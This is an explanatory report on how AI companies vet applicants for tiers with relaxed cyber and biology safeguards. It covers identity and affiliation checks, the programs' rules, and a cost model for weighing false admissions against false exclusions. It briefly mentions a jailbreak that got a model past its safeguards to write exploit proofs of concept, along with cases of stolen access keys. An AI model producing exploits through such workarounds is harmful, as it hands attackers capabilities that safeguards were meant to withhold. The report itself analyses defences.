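# Vetting users for AI tiers with relaxed cyber and biology safeguards: the costs of error and how to measure them

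## What is a trusted-access tier, and what counts as a vetting error?

Companies that sell access to large AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, block much of the work in cybersecurity and biology by default. Much of that work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve protection or research but can also cause harm. Blanket blocks also stop security staff and scientists who have good reasons for doing the work, so both companies now run programs that let users ask them to lift some of the blocks. Applicants give evidence of who they are, whom they work for and what they want the model for, and the company decides whether to grant the request.

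In making that decision, the company may let in someone who means harm or turn away someone with a legitimate need. Before anyone can count these mistakes or estimate the harm they cause, they need to know what the check decides and which failures are due to it rather than to other safeguards.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

Security teams often need a proof of concept, a small working program that shows an attacker could exploit a given software flaw. It helps them decide which flaws to fix first, and running it again after a repair shows whether the repair worked. The same program would help an attacker break in, and an attacker may ask for it in the same words as a defender. Defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, as OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Even a request to find the vulnerabilities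 in "my code" could come before a patch or before an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions have slowed good-faith work because of this ambiguity.

People who read the prompts can still disagree about them. In June 2026 Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that let Anthropic's Fable model write proofs of concept. Axios reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and judged that the prompts supported defensive work.

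Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on the toxic components of snake venom. A smaller case is the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) places this question in a grey zone where the harm depends on who is asking and why, not on the content.

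A longer conversation does not solve this problem. Everything a model can learn about its user from the chat comes from the user, and anyone can claim a job they don't have. A harmful project may also consist mostly of questions that each look ordinary. Wybitul concludes that a system limited to the text will refuse some legitimate requests and answer some harmful ones, however well its developers build it, because the text does not contain the information needed to tell them apart.

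### What the default safeguards block, and what a tier lifts

The default safeguards are the refusals and automatic blocks that apply to every user the company has not vetted. Developers train the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. They also use classifiers, which are automatic filters that read requests or answers and block those they flag as risky. Another model may still answer a blocked request. When a biology classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which has less biological skill.

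These filters can be very broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but it still sent questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design there. In cybersecurity, ordinary users of Fable 5.1 may use it to discover vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

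A trusted-access tier is a level of access at which a company lifts some default safeguards for vetted users. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) compares responses to a request for a working exploit, with documentation, for a publicly known flaw. For an ordinary user, the system flagged the chat or the model declined and offered safer substitutes, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live system. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a variant for a smaller group under stronger verification, built the attack workflow and tested it on a local server. OpenAI now calls its tiers Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for advanced authorised testing.

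In that demonstration, the tier mainly allowed requests that the model would otherwise refuse. OpenAI trained the first GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5. In biology, users outside a tier get answers from a weaker model, so admission can also give them access to greater capability.

Some blocks apply to everyone, including vetted users. In mid-2026 Anthropic divided its cyber blocks into prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Defenders could apply for relief only from the dual-use blocks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses as one layer of protection, separate from safety training and monitoring. Monitoring here means watching what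 admitted users do so that the company can stop misuse and withdraw access.

### Identity, affiliation and intent

Vetting covers every check used to decide whether to admit an applicant to a tier. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists the usual requirements: a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. Much of this is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, borrowed from banking, which establishes who a customer is and whether they are barred or high-risk. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue for extending the banking model to biology because current tools cannot reliably predict whether a new biological design is dangerous, but a company can at least assess whether it trusts the person requesting the design.

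A reviewer can check an applicant's identity and affiliation against records that others keep, such as a government's passport records or a university's staff list. No such record exists for intent, which concerns what the applicant will do with the access, and often only the applicant knows that. A program can examine the applicant's stated purpose, but if it tests whether that purpose suits the applicant's institution, it is relying on affiliation again. When Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025, its staff examined the organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with company policies and its information security. These criteria are relevant to whether a customer should be trusted, but they don't establish what the individual user intends.

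The indirect evidence still has value. Wybitul expects ID checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as an audit trail for investigators after an incident. But a genuine passport doesn't show whether its holder is malicious.

How far a credential should move a reviewer depends on how much more common it is among legitimate applicants than among malicious ones. In terms of odds:

*odds of malice after a pass = odds before × (share of malicious applicants who pass ÷ share of legitimate applicants who pass)*

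The odds that an applicant is malicious before the check come from the base rate, the share of applicants who would misuse the tier. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and that an identity check passes 99% of legitimate applicants and 90% of malicious ones. An applicant who passes still has about a one in 1,100 chance of being malicious. Now suppose the check is instead for a post at a recognised institution, which 60% of legitimate applicants and 20% of malicious ones hold. Passing this check lowers the chance to about one in 3,000. Among applicants without a post, about one in 500 is malicious, so a program that refused them all would turn away roughly 500 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stopped.

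The 20% would not stay fixed either, because people who mean harm can acquire whatever a program checks for. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, and that a malicious insider with a real job could misuse a tool slowly and carefully.

A record of good work also leaves doubt about whether a user is an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group who had broken into and extorted companies. The attacker claimed that two of those companies had paid them legitimate bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000. If the claim is true, this attacker also had a defender's credentials.

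Affiliation can also raise suspicion without establishing whether someone intends harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz describes a scientist who asked Anthropic's Claude model for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful. Anthropic could tell that the work would take place at a military research institute, but Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic shut the work down anyway. Volz does not present the scientist as a member of a vetted tier, but a reviewer of applications would face the same uncertainty with less evidence, because an applicant has not yet used the tier.

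### The four outcomes

Setting what an applicant would do against what the company decides gives four possible results.

| The applicant's use would be | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Correct: the work goes ahead | **False exclusion** |
| Malicious | **False admission** | Correct: the default safeguards still apply |

A false admission occurs when a program admits an applicant who will misuse the tier. A false exclusion occurs when it refuses an applicant who would use the tier legitimately, or when its rules keep such a person from applying at all. An independent researcher, for example, may find that a tier is open only to organisations. Wybitul raises the case of a scientist whose country does not issue the certificate a program requires. Neither will appear in a count of rejected applications.

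The term "false positive" is too ambiguous to name either vetting error. It means refusing an honest person if vetting is a search for malicious applicants, but approving a malicious person if vetting is a search for trustworthy ones. Anthropic uses the term in a third sense, for a classifier that flags harmless content.

Whether a decision counts as either error depends on the tier. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an applicant for a higher tier who qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. A penetration tester, whom clients pay to attack their systems, may therefore be admitted to a tier that covers little of the job. In the table, this person counts as a false exclusion from the higher tier, even though Anthropic has admitted them to the program.

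Some people are honest when they apply but later decide to misuse the tier, perhaps after a quarrel with an employer or under pressure from someone else. Even a faultless review would leave some false admissions of this kind, because the definition above includes anyone admitted who goes on to misuse the tier, and no reviewer can find an intention that does not yet exist.

A stolen account is a failure of account security rather than a vetting error. The applicant was and remains legitimate, and the harm comes from someone who never went through vetting, so stricter vetting of the applicant would not have prevented it. Anthropic's threat report describes a similar case from outside the vetted tiers, in which attackers stole a legitimate organisation's key to an AI service and used it against other targets for roughly three weeks. Programs respond to this risk with login rules and reporting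 duties. OpenAI, for example, requires its biology customers to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours.

### Vetting errors and classifier errors

Vetting assesses a person or an organisation, while a classifier assesses individual requests and often keeps running after a user is approved. Anthropic warns approved security users that they may still meet refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. These are classifier errors, not false exclusions. Blocks can also occur because an administrator has not switched the access on or because the task falls outside the tier, and Anthropic asks users to rule out both.

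A safeguard failure can also be mistaken for a vetting error. If a user who never applied gets a harmful answer through a jailbreak, the default safeguards have failed, but nobody was falsely admitted to the tier.

Companies report classifier errors per request, so their published figures don't measure the share of honest applicants a program turns away. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refused around 0.5% of queries, according to a figure Wybitul cites. Anthropic says the newest cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer wrongful blocks than before. An average over all requests can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but a virologist might face it all day.

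The two kinds of error affect each other. When a company narrows an overbroad classifier, fewer people need a tier, and wrongly refusing an applicant does less harm. The blocks that remain inside a tier limit what a wrongly admitted user can do. For example, OpenAI still blocks credential theft and malware deployment for its vetted defenders. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its current cyber tiers, OpenAI states that it does not expect identification and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work in combination with the other safeguards.

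User vetting is harder to test than a request classifier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes training a model to refuse harmful requests as a "tame" problem, with clear boundaries and criteria for success, and validating know-your-customer information as a "wicked" one, open-ended and without a final fix. A classifier is close to a tame problem because its developers can run thousands of labelled requests through it and count the mistakes. No company has a comparable set of applicants labelled with their true intentions.

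## What do the programs check, and whom do their rules leave out?

The programs cannot check intentions directly, so they check evidence such as a passport, a business registration or a professional certificate. Applicants must also show that they can keep an account secure. Each requirement excludes some honest people who cannot meet it. OpenAI opened its cyber program in February 2026, and Anthropic divided its own into three tiers that October. Both companies have kept revising their rules, so an applicant who fails one month may qualify in another.

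### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic offered vetted security staff a single level of relaxed cyber safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, which also cover Mythos, its most capable model line. People on the free plan cannot apply.

Defense Access covers the daily work of a security team, such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations can apply, and so can individuals, including independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software. An individual presents a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they do, and Anthropic aims to decide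 within two days.

Organisations must also attest that staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and that they replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method must resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys.

Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations, adds penetration testing, exploit development and the building of offensive tools. Up to 75 people in an organisation may use it. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks, but high demand is currently slowing reviews. The organisation must attest that it has further controls, including company-owned accounts, devices under its control, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks.

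The evidence depends on what kind of applicant it is:

- An in-house team documents its employer's security program, for instance with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, or a paid bug bounty program at least 12 months old. It names its leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supplies staff certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Government teams skip the first requirement.
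- A testing firm needs one credential in its own name. A recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, is enough, and so is an accreditation such as CREST.
- A smaller firm with no such credential must have been in business for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

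These lists make some false exclusions predictable. For example, they would exclude a skilled tester who left a job six months ago to work alone and whose new firm has no CVE credit or accreditation. The firm is too new and is one tester short of the minimum. The tester could apply for Defense Access as an individual, but that tier does not cover penetration testing.

Specialized Access permits authorised testing of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers, along with research into the most severe techniques. It allows up to 25 users per organisation. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test these systems and explain what work they cannot do under Red Team Access. They also need single sign-on, which puts all staff logins under the organisation's control, and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews each application in depth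 with the US government and sets no target time for finishing. Anthropic does not specify in its instructions whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

Some members of the Specialized Access tier came from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. The project gave an early Mythos model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic moved these members into the tier without asking them to seek approval again for current models.

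### How far the evidence reaches

Anthropic prefers evidence that its staff can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For the security controls, it relies on the applicant's own attestation. It can enforce some of them afterwards by keeping a workspace inactive in its developer console until the key settings comply, but no software setting can confirm that an employer ran its background checks.

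The programs also approve organisations, whose administrators can then add colleagues without a new application. In the two higher tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to everyone in the organisation. The employer therefore does most of the vetting for many users, and a malicious employee could gain access through an honest employer's application.

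Other rules exclude people for reasons unrelated to their character or skill. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although organisations that already have an exemption for certain models may keep that exemption. By default, the program also requires human review of automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this review, so Bedrock customers without an exemption cannot join through that service.

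Earlier in October, Anthropic also published reasons why it might turn an organisation down. It considered whether defence was the organisation's main business, whether it could confirm the organisation's identity, and whether someone might divert the capabilities or compel access to them. It took more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Under these criteria, a defender could fail because of the laws of the country it works in. Anthropic's current instructions omit the list, so applicants cannot tell whether reviewers still apply it.

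If Anthropic refuses an applicant, the applicant keeps any lower tier it qualified for and can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic describes no appeal to a different reviewer. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Some people outside the program can still benefit from it indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it, which someone who receives only a finished patch cannot do. A vetted security firm can therefore apply to use Claude on its customers' systems if its own staff run the model and review everything they hand over. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

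### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI wants to leave less to reviewers' judgment. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and more automation over time. It argues that no central body should decide who gets to defend themselves. The current Daybreak tiers come closest to that aim for individuals, who follow a checklist on a website.

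An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a supported region. OpenAI then takes the applicant through these steps:

1. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords, and registers at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical key that meets the FIDO2 standard and stores a credential nobody can copy off the device.
2. The applicant saves recovery keys and signs in again.
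3. The applicant completes the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this includes a government ID, KYC checks and other signals of trust such as the health of the device. Persona, an identity-verification company, conducts it.
4. The applicant chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak and looks up the result.

Completing every step does not guarantee approval. Existing members had until October 1, 2026, to meet the hardware-key rule or lose their access.

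The hardware key protects against account theft but does not screen out malicious applicants. Requiring the key can still stop an honest applicant, because OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts. Those users depend on their employer to apply.

An organisation goes through a longer review. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that the organisation fills in an intake form, and Persona then runs a "Know Your Business" check, the company equivalent of a KYC check. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and decides whether the organisation may have Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both. Red requires single sign-on. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs a further approval, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from IP addresses on an agreed list.

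OpenAI considers factors including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor measures the value of admitting an applicant and has little to do with malice. An honest security team at a rural hospital could score lower on it than a firm whose software protects thousands of networks.

Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although a few may hold it as an exception. This restriction matters more with each new model, because Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Without an exception, an independent researcher who passes every check still faces the standard safeguards on those two models. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, gives individuals adjusted safeguards on models up to Mythos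 5.2.

If OpenAI's identity check fails, the applicant can try again only if the website offers another attempt. Support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may never learn what to correct. Organisations, however, can ask their OpenAI account team to correct a mistake about their eligibility.

OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical problem made its automated verification go wrong for some individual Blue accounts. After fixing the problem, it removed access from those accounts, apologised and invited the holders to reapply, without promising to readmit them. The removals are not evidence that any holder was malicious, and the legitimate ones lost access through no fault of their own.

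### Biology: institutions only

OpenAI runs three access programs for biology, and all of them admit organisations, not individuals.

Trusted Access for Biology Research relaxes the safeguards on OpenAI's general models. OpenAI checks identity, affiliation and purpose, and asks the organisation to attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against malicious insiders and a named person who oversees use of the program. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. Customers other than some government bodies must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms. That clause might deter a small laboratory that would pass every check.

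The Life Science Research Special Access Program is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Members get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block material associated with weaponisation. A laboratory without a service agreement cannot join the program, but it can apply to the Biology Research tier, where OpenAI's standard terms apply to customers with no other agreement.

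The third program controls access to GPT‑Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. When OpenAI launched it in April 2026, only enterprise customers in the United States could qualify. OpenAI opened the program to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). For almost five months, a vaccine institute in Europe could not qualify because of its location.

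Applicants for GPT‑Rosalind must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, govern it well and restrict the model to approved staff on secure systems. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form also required a government ID check and basic information about the business. If OpenAI could not admit an organisation, it said the organisation might be eligible later.

An independent biologist cannot join any of the three programs. Anthropic's cyber program would not help either, because even its highest tier leaves the biology safeguards in place.

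### Where the programs differ

In every program the company that writes the rules also judges the applications. Only Specialized Access formally brings in an outside body.

| Program | Who may apply | What applicants show | What stays blocked | Who decides | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business details; security work; login controls for organisations | Work reserved for higher tiers | Anthropic | Reapply after seven days |
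| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Testing credentials or a documented security program; staff and device controls | Critical-infrastructure testing; the most severe techniques | Anthropic | Keep any lower tier; reapply after seven days |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems; need beyond Red Team Access | Uses banned in all tiers, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks | Anthropic, with the US government | Keep any lower tier; reapply after seven days |
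| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue for individuals | Adults in supported regions with a paid plan | Government ID; Persona's checks; hardware key | Cyber-specialised models; standard safeguards stay on GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | Retry only if offered; support cannot override |
| OpenAI: Daybreak for organisations | Blue: enterprises and governments; Red: businesses and enterprises | Business check; intended work; single sign-on for Red | Unauthorised testing and other abuse, even in Red | OpenAI | Account team can correct eligibility mistakes |
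| OpenAI: Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority and purpose; insider-risk controls | Uses outside the approved application | OpenAI | No appeal listed |
| OpenAI: Life Science Special Access | Select institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls; intended use | Weaponisation and other acute risks | OpenAI | No appeal listed |
| OpenAI: GPT‑Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | Public benefit, governance and security | Use by unapproved staff | OpenAI | Preview applicants might qualify later |

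Some rules exclude applicants regardless of who reviews them. OpenAI turns away a 17-year-old bug hunter, an individual who wants Daybreak Red and anyone in an unsupported region. An institution without a service agreement cannot request Special Access, and a Bedrock customer without a data-retention exemption cannot use Anthropic's program there. OpenAI's rule on data retention is looser. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI would keep no record of requests, but an organisation can request it separately. To combine it with GPT-6 Cyber, it generally has to set up an additional safety-processing system.

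Other refusals depend on a reviewer's judgment about whether a project has clear public benefit, whether an institution governs its research well enough, or whether a team needs more than Red Team Access allows. Many decisions combine rules and judgment. Anthropic's evidence lists effectively exclude applicants who can't meet them, but meeting them does not guarantee approval, so a reviewer still has discretion over everyone else.

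Anyone can read a published rule and work out which legitimate users it excludes, even if none of them ever apply. Outsiders have a much harder time spotting a mistaken judgment, because the company keeps its evidence and reasons private.

### The White House's trusted partners

The US government also helps choose who may use some models before their general release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and the two select those partners together. Early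 access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for who can be a partner. The order also specifies that it cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence for new models.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement within weeks. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that the company limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it did not want such releases to become the long-term answer.

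Accounts differ on how much control officials had. Quartz (2026) described the result as a state-curated access list, which OpenAI accepted only after federal officials pressed it to delay the release. A White House official said that the administration does not approve releases and that companies alone decide their timing and scope. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argued that if companies need approval for their partner lists, the government controls distribution in practice without legislation. OpenAI confirmed that officials asked for the limit and knew the names, but its statement leaves unclear whether they could remove any.

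The administration finished the framework by August 1 and previewed it to selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the text, and that nobody outside the process could say which partners would qualify or whether foreign governments could. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that officials from several parts of the administration would take part in reviews and that detailed logs would record who used the models.

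Secrecy about the rules may favour some applicants. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that the largest laboratories had seen the rules, while smaller and open-source developers, whom officials had largely left out of the preview, had to work without knowing them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as coveted in corporate America but hard for people outside the administration to understand.

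A company that fails to get on the list cannot tell whether officials applied a rule or used their own judgment, because the criteria are not published. The executive order also creates no right that the company could enforce against the government in court.

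## How should the two kinds of error be weighed against each other?

Every rule in these programs reflects a judgment about how many honest applicants a company may turn away to keep out one who means harm. Requiring a decade of published security research would admit few attackers but also few defenders, while requiring only an email address would admit nearly everyone. To choose a rule between those extremes, a company has to measure the harm from both errors on a common scale.

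### The rule for one applicant

Suppose a reviewer has studied an applicant's evidence and puts the probability that the applicant is malicious at *p*. If the applicant is malicious, admission leads to the added harm *H*, which is the expected harm beyond what that person could do without the tier. If the applicant is legitimate, admission brings the added benefit *B*, the value of the tier beyond what the default model and other tools give. A refusal brings neither. On average, then, admission does more good than harm when

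*pH < (1 − p)B*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p(B + H) < B*, or

*p < B ÷ (B + H)*

The right-hand side is the admission threshold, the probability of malice above which refusing an applicant has a lower expected loss than admitting them. If *H* is 1,000 times *B*, the threshold is one in 1,001, and a reviewer who is 99.8% sure that an applicant is honest should still refuse.

Banks face the same choice when they screen credit card payments. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argues that a decision-maker should pick the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. A bank may, for example, rationally decline a large payment that is probably legitimate.

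The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, so whoever sets it has to decide how many wrongly refused defenders or scientists would be as bad as one wrongly admitted attacker, but doesn't have to convert everything into dollars. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) calls this kind of choice an inherently subjective value judgment. People have to make that judgment before a formula can combine it with the other inputs.

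### An example with 10,000 applicants

A company writes rules for a whole pool of applicants, so *p* now stands for the base rate. Let *q* be the share of malicious applicants the program admits and *r* the share of legitimate applicants it refuses. Among *N* applicants, *Np* are malicious, and each one who gets in costs *H*. The other *N(1 − p)* are legitimate, and each one refused loses *B*. The total cost of error is

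*N[pqH + (1 − p)rB]*

The following figures are invented. A program receives 10,000 applications, 10 of them from malicious people. It admits 20% of the malicious applicants and refuses 5% of the legitimate ones. The tier is worth $10,000 to each legitimate user, and each malicious user would do $10 million of added harm. The last column shows the results if that harm is $10 billion instead.

| Policy | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Cost if H = $10 million | Cost if H = $10 billion |
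|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 10 | 0 | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,990 | $99.9 million | $99.9 million |
| Vet | 2 | about 500 | about $25 million | about $20 billion |

At $10 million, vetting is far cheaper than either blanket policy, although it turns away about 500 legitimate people to stop eight malicious ones. Only about 1.6% of the people it refuses are malicious, but that is still about 16 times the admission threshold of 0.1%, so refusing them is right at these costs. About one in 4,750 of the people it admits is malicious, which is well below the threshold, so admitting them is also right.

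The same vetting would be the best choice only if a malicious user did between about $620,000 and $47 million of damage. Below that range, admitting everyone would cost less, because the refusals would cost more than the damage they prevented. Above it, refusing everyone would cost less, because the damage from even two false admissions would exceed the benefit of admitting legitimate users.

These totals leave out the cost of the checks. Commercial identity checks cost under $2 per user, according to Wybitul, or less than $20,000 for the whole pool. If each application needed $500 of staff time, the reviews would cost $5 million, as much as the total cost of the false exclusions.

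The totals also measure how far a policy falls short of perfect decisions, not its overall gain or loss. Compared with refusing everyone, the vetting at $10 million gives legitimate users about $95 million of benefit and causes $20 million of harm, a net gain of about $75 million.

Elkan shows how easily people confuse the two measures, using a table of costs published with a well-known set of loan data. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. Imagined side by side, one bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one of each kind, while another lends to four customers who all repay. By the table's costs, the difference between the banks is 6, but their assets would differ by 8. The table is wrong because it includes the forgone profit on a refused customer as a cost but leaves out the profit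 on an accepted one.

A vetting program's cost of error can rise as the program grows, even when the growth does more good than harm. If 10,000 more legitimate people applied and the program refused 5% of them, its cost of error would rise by $5 million, but the people it admitted would gain $95 million. The error formula works for comparing ways to vet the same applicants. A company deciding whether to open a tier to more people should also count the gains.

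### Trading one error for the other

A company usually can't choose *q* and *r* separately. Suppose reviewers score each applicant's evidence. Legitimate applicants tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap because some malicious applicants have good credentials and some honest ones have poor paperwork. Raising the pass mark therefore keeps out more of both groups.

Signal detection theory deals with this problem. Engineers first used it with radar in the Second World War, when operators had to decide whether a faint echo was an aircraft, and David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in a 1966 textbook. Scurich and colleagues apply it to US airports, where officials choose some passengers for quicker screening because they seem low-risk. In the terms used here, their rule is to admit an applicant when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a legitimate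 person as from a malicious one, where

*β = (H ÷ B) × (p ÷ (1 − p))*

This form of the threshold rule separates what the company knows before reading an application, which sets β, from what the application adds.

In the example with $10 million of harm, β is almost exactly 1, because the harm is 1,000 times the benefit and malicious applicants are about 1,000 times rarer than legitimate ones. Reviewers' error rates then depend on how well the evidence separates the two groups. The usual measure of this is d′, the distance between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. If β is 1 and the scores follow bell curves, the best pass mark gives the same error rate for both groups: about 31% at a d′ of 1, 16% at 2 and 7% at 3. Scurich and colleagues report that common diagnostic tests usually have a d′ between 1 and 2. A blood test for prostate cancer has a d′ of 2.0, and a test that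 the US Navy used to predict success in a job has a d′ of 0.6 to 0.8.

The invented vetting program has a d′ of about 2.5, which is better than most of those tests, but its pass mark is a little too low. With the same evidence and a stricter mark, it would admit about one malicious applicant, refuse about 1,070 legitimate ones and cost $21 million instead of $25 million. With weaker evidence, at a d′ of 1, even the best pass mark would cost about $62 million. In this example, the company would gain more from better evidence than from a better pass mark.

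Some organisations set a limit on one kind of error instead of explicitly weighing the two. If a program with a d′ of 2 admits no more than 10% of malicious applicants, it has to refuse about 23% of legitimate ones. A 1% limit raises that to about 62%. Choosing a limit still trades one error against the other, but the organisation doesn't state how much harm it thinks must be prevented to justify refusing a legitimate applicant.

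### What this means for cyber and biology

If each malicious user would do $10 billion of harm, the vetting that worked well when the harm was $10 million costs 200 times as much as refusing everyone. Vetting that still turns away 5% of legitimate applicants would do better than refusing everyone only if it admitted fewer than about 0.1% of malicious ones. With 10 malicious people in each pool of 10,000, that limit is roughly one false admission per hundred pools.

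A stricter pass mark hardly helps. With the same evidence and the best pass mark, the program would refuse about 94% of legitimate applicants, and the combined loss from both kinds of error would be only 3% lower than if it refused everybody. The program would need much better evidence, or some way to limit what an admitted user can do.

Much cyber misuse probably resembles the $10 million case more closely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 73% of the estimated extra harm from AI-assisted attacks to common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, although that share follows partly from the design of its model. Harm spread over many moderate incidents is like card fraud, which a bank can tolerate at a low level while it looks for the people responsible. An attack on a power grid is different, so a tier that lifts blocks on testing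 such systems needs a much lower threshold than one for ordinary malware analysis.

Biology is closer to the $10 billion case if one user could start an epidemic. That would support admitting only institutions, as OpenAI's biology programs do, or keeping some safeguards in place for everyone. But the rule multiplies *H* by the base rate, so a high *H* alone doesn't justify either policy. If only one biology applicant in a million were malicious, β would return to about 1 even at $10 billion, and the original vetting would again beat both blanket policies. An argument for very strict biology vetting therefore requires estimates of both how many malicious people apply and how much harm they could do.

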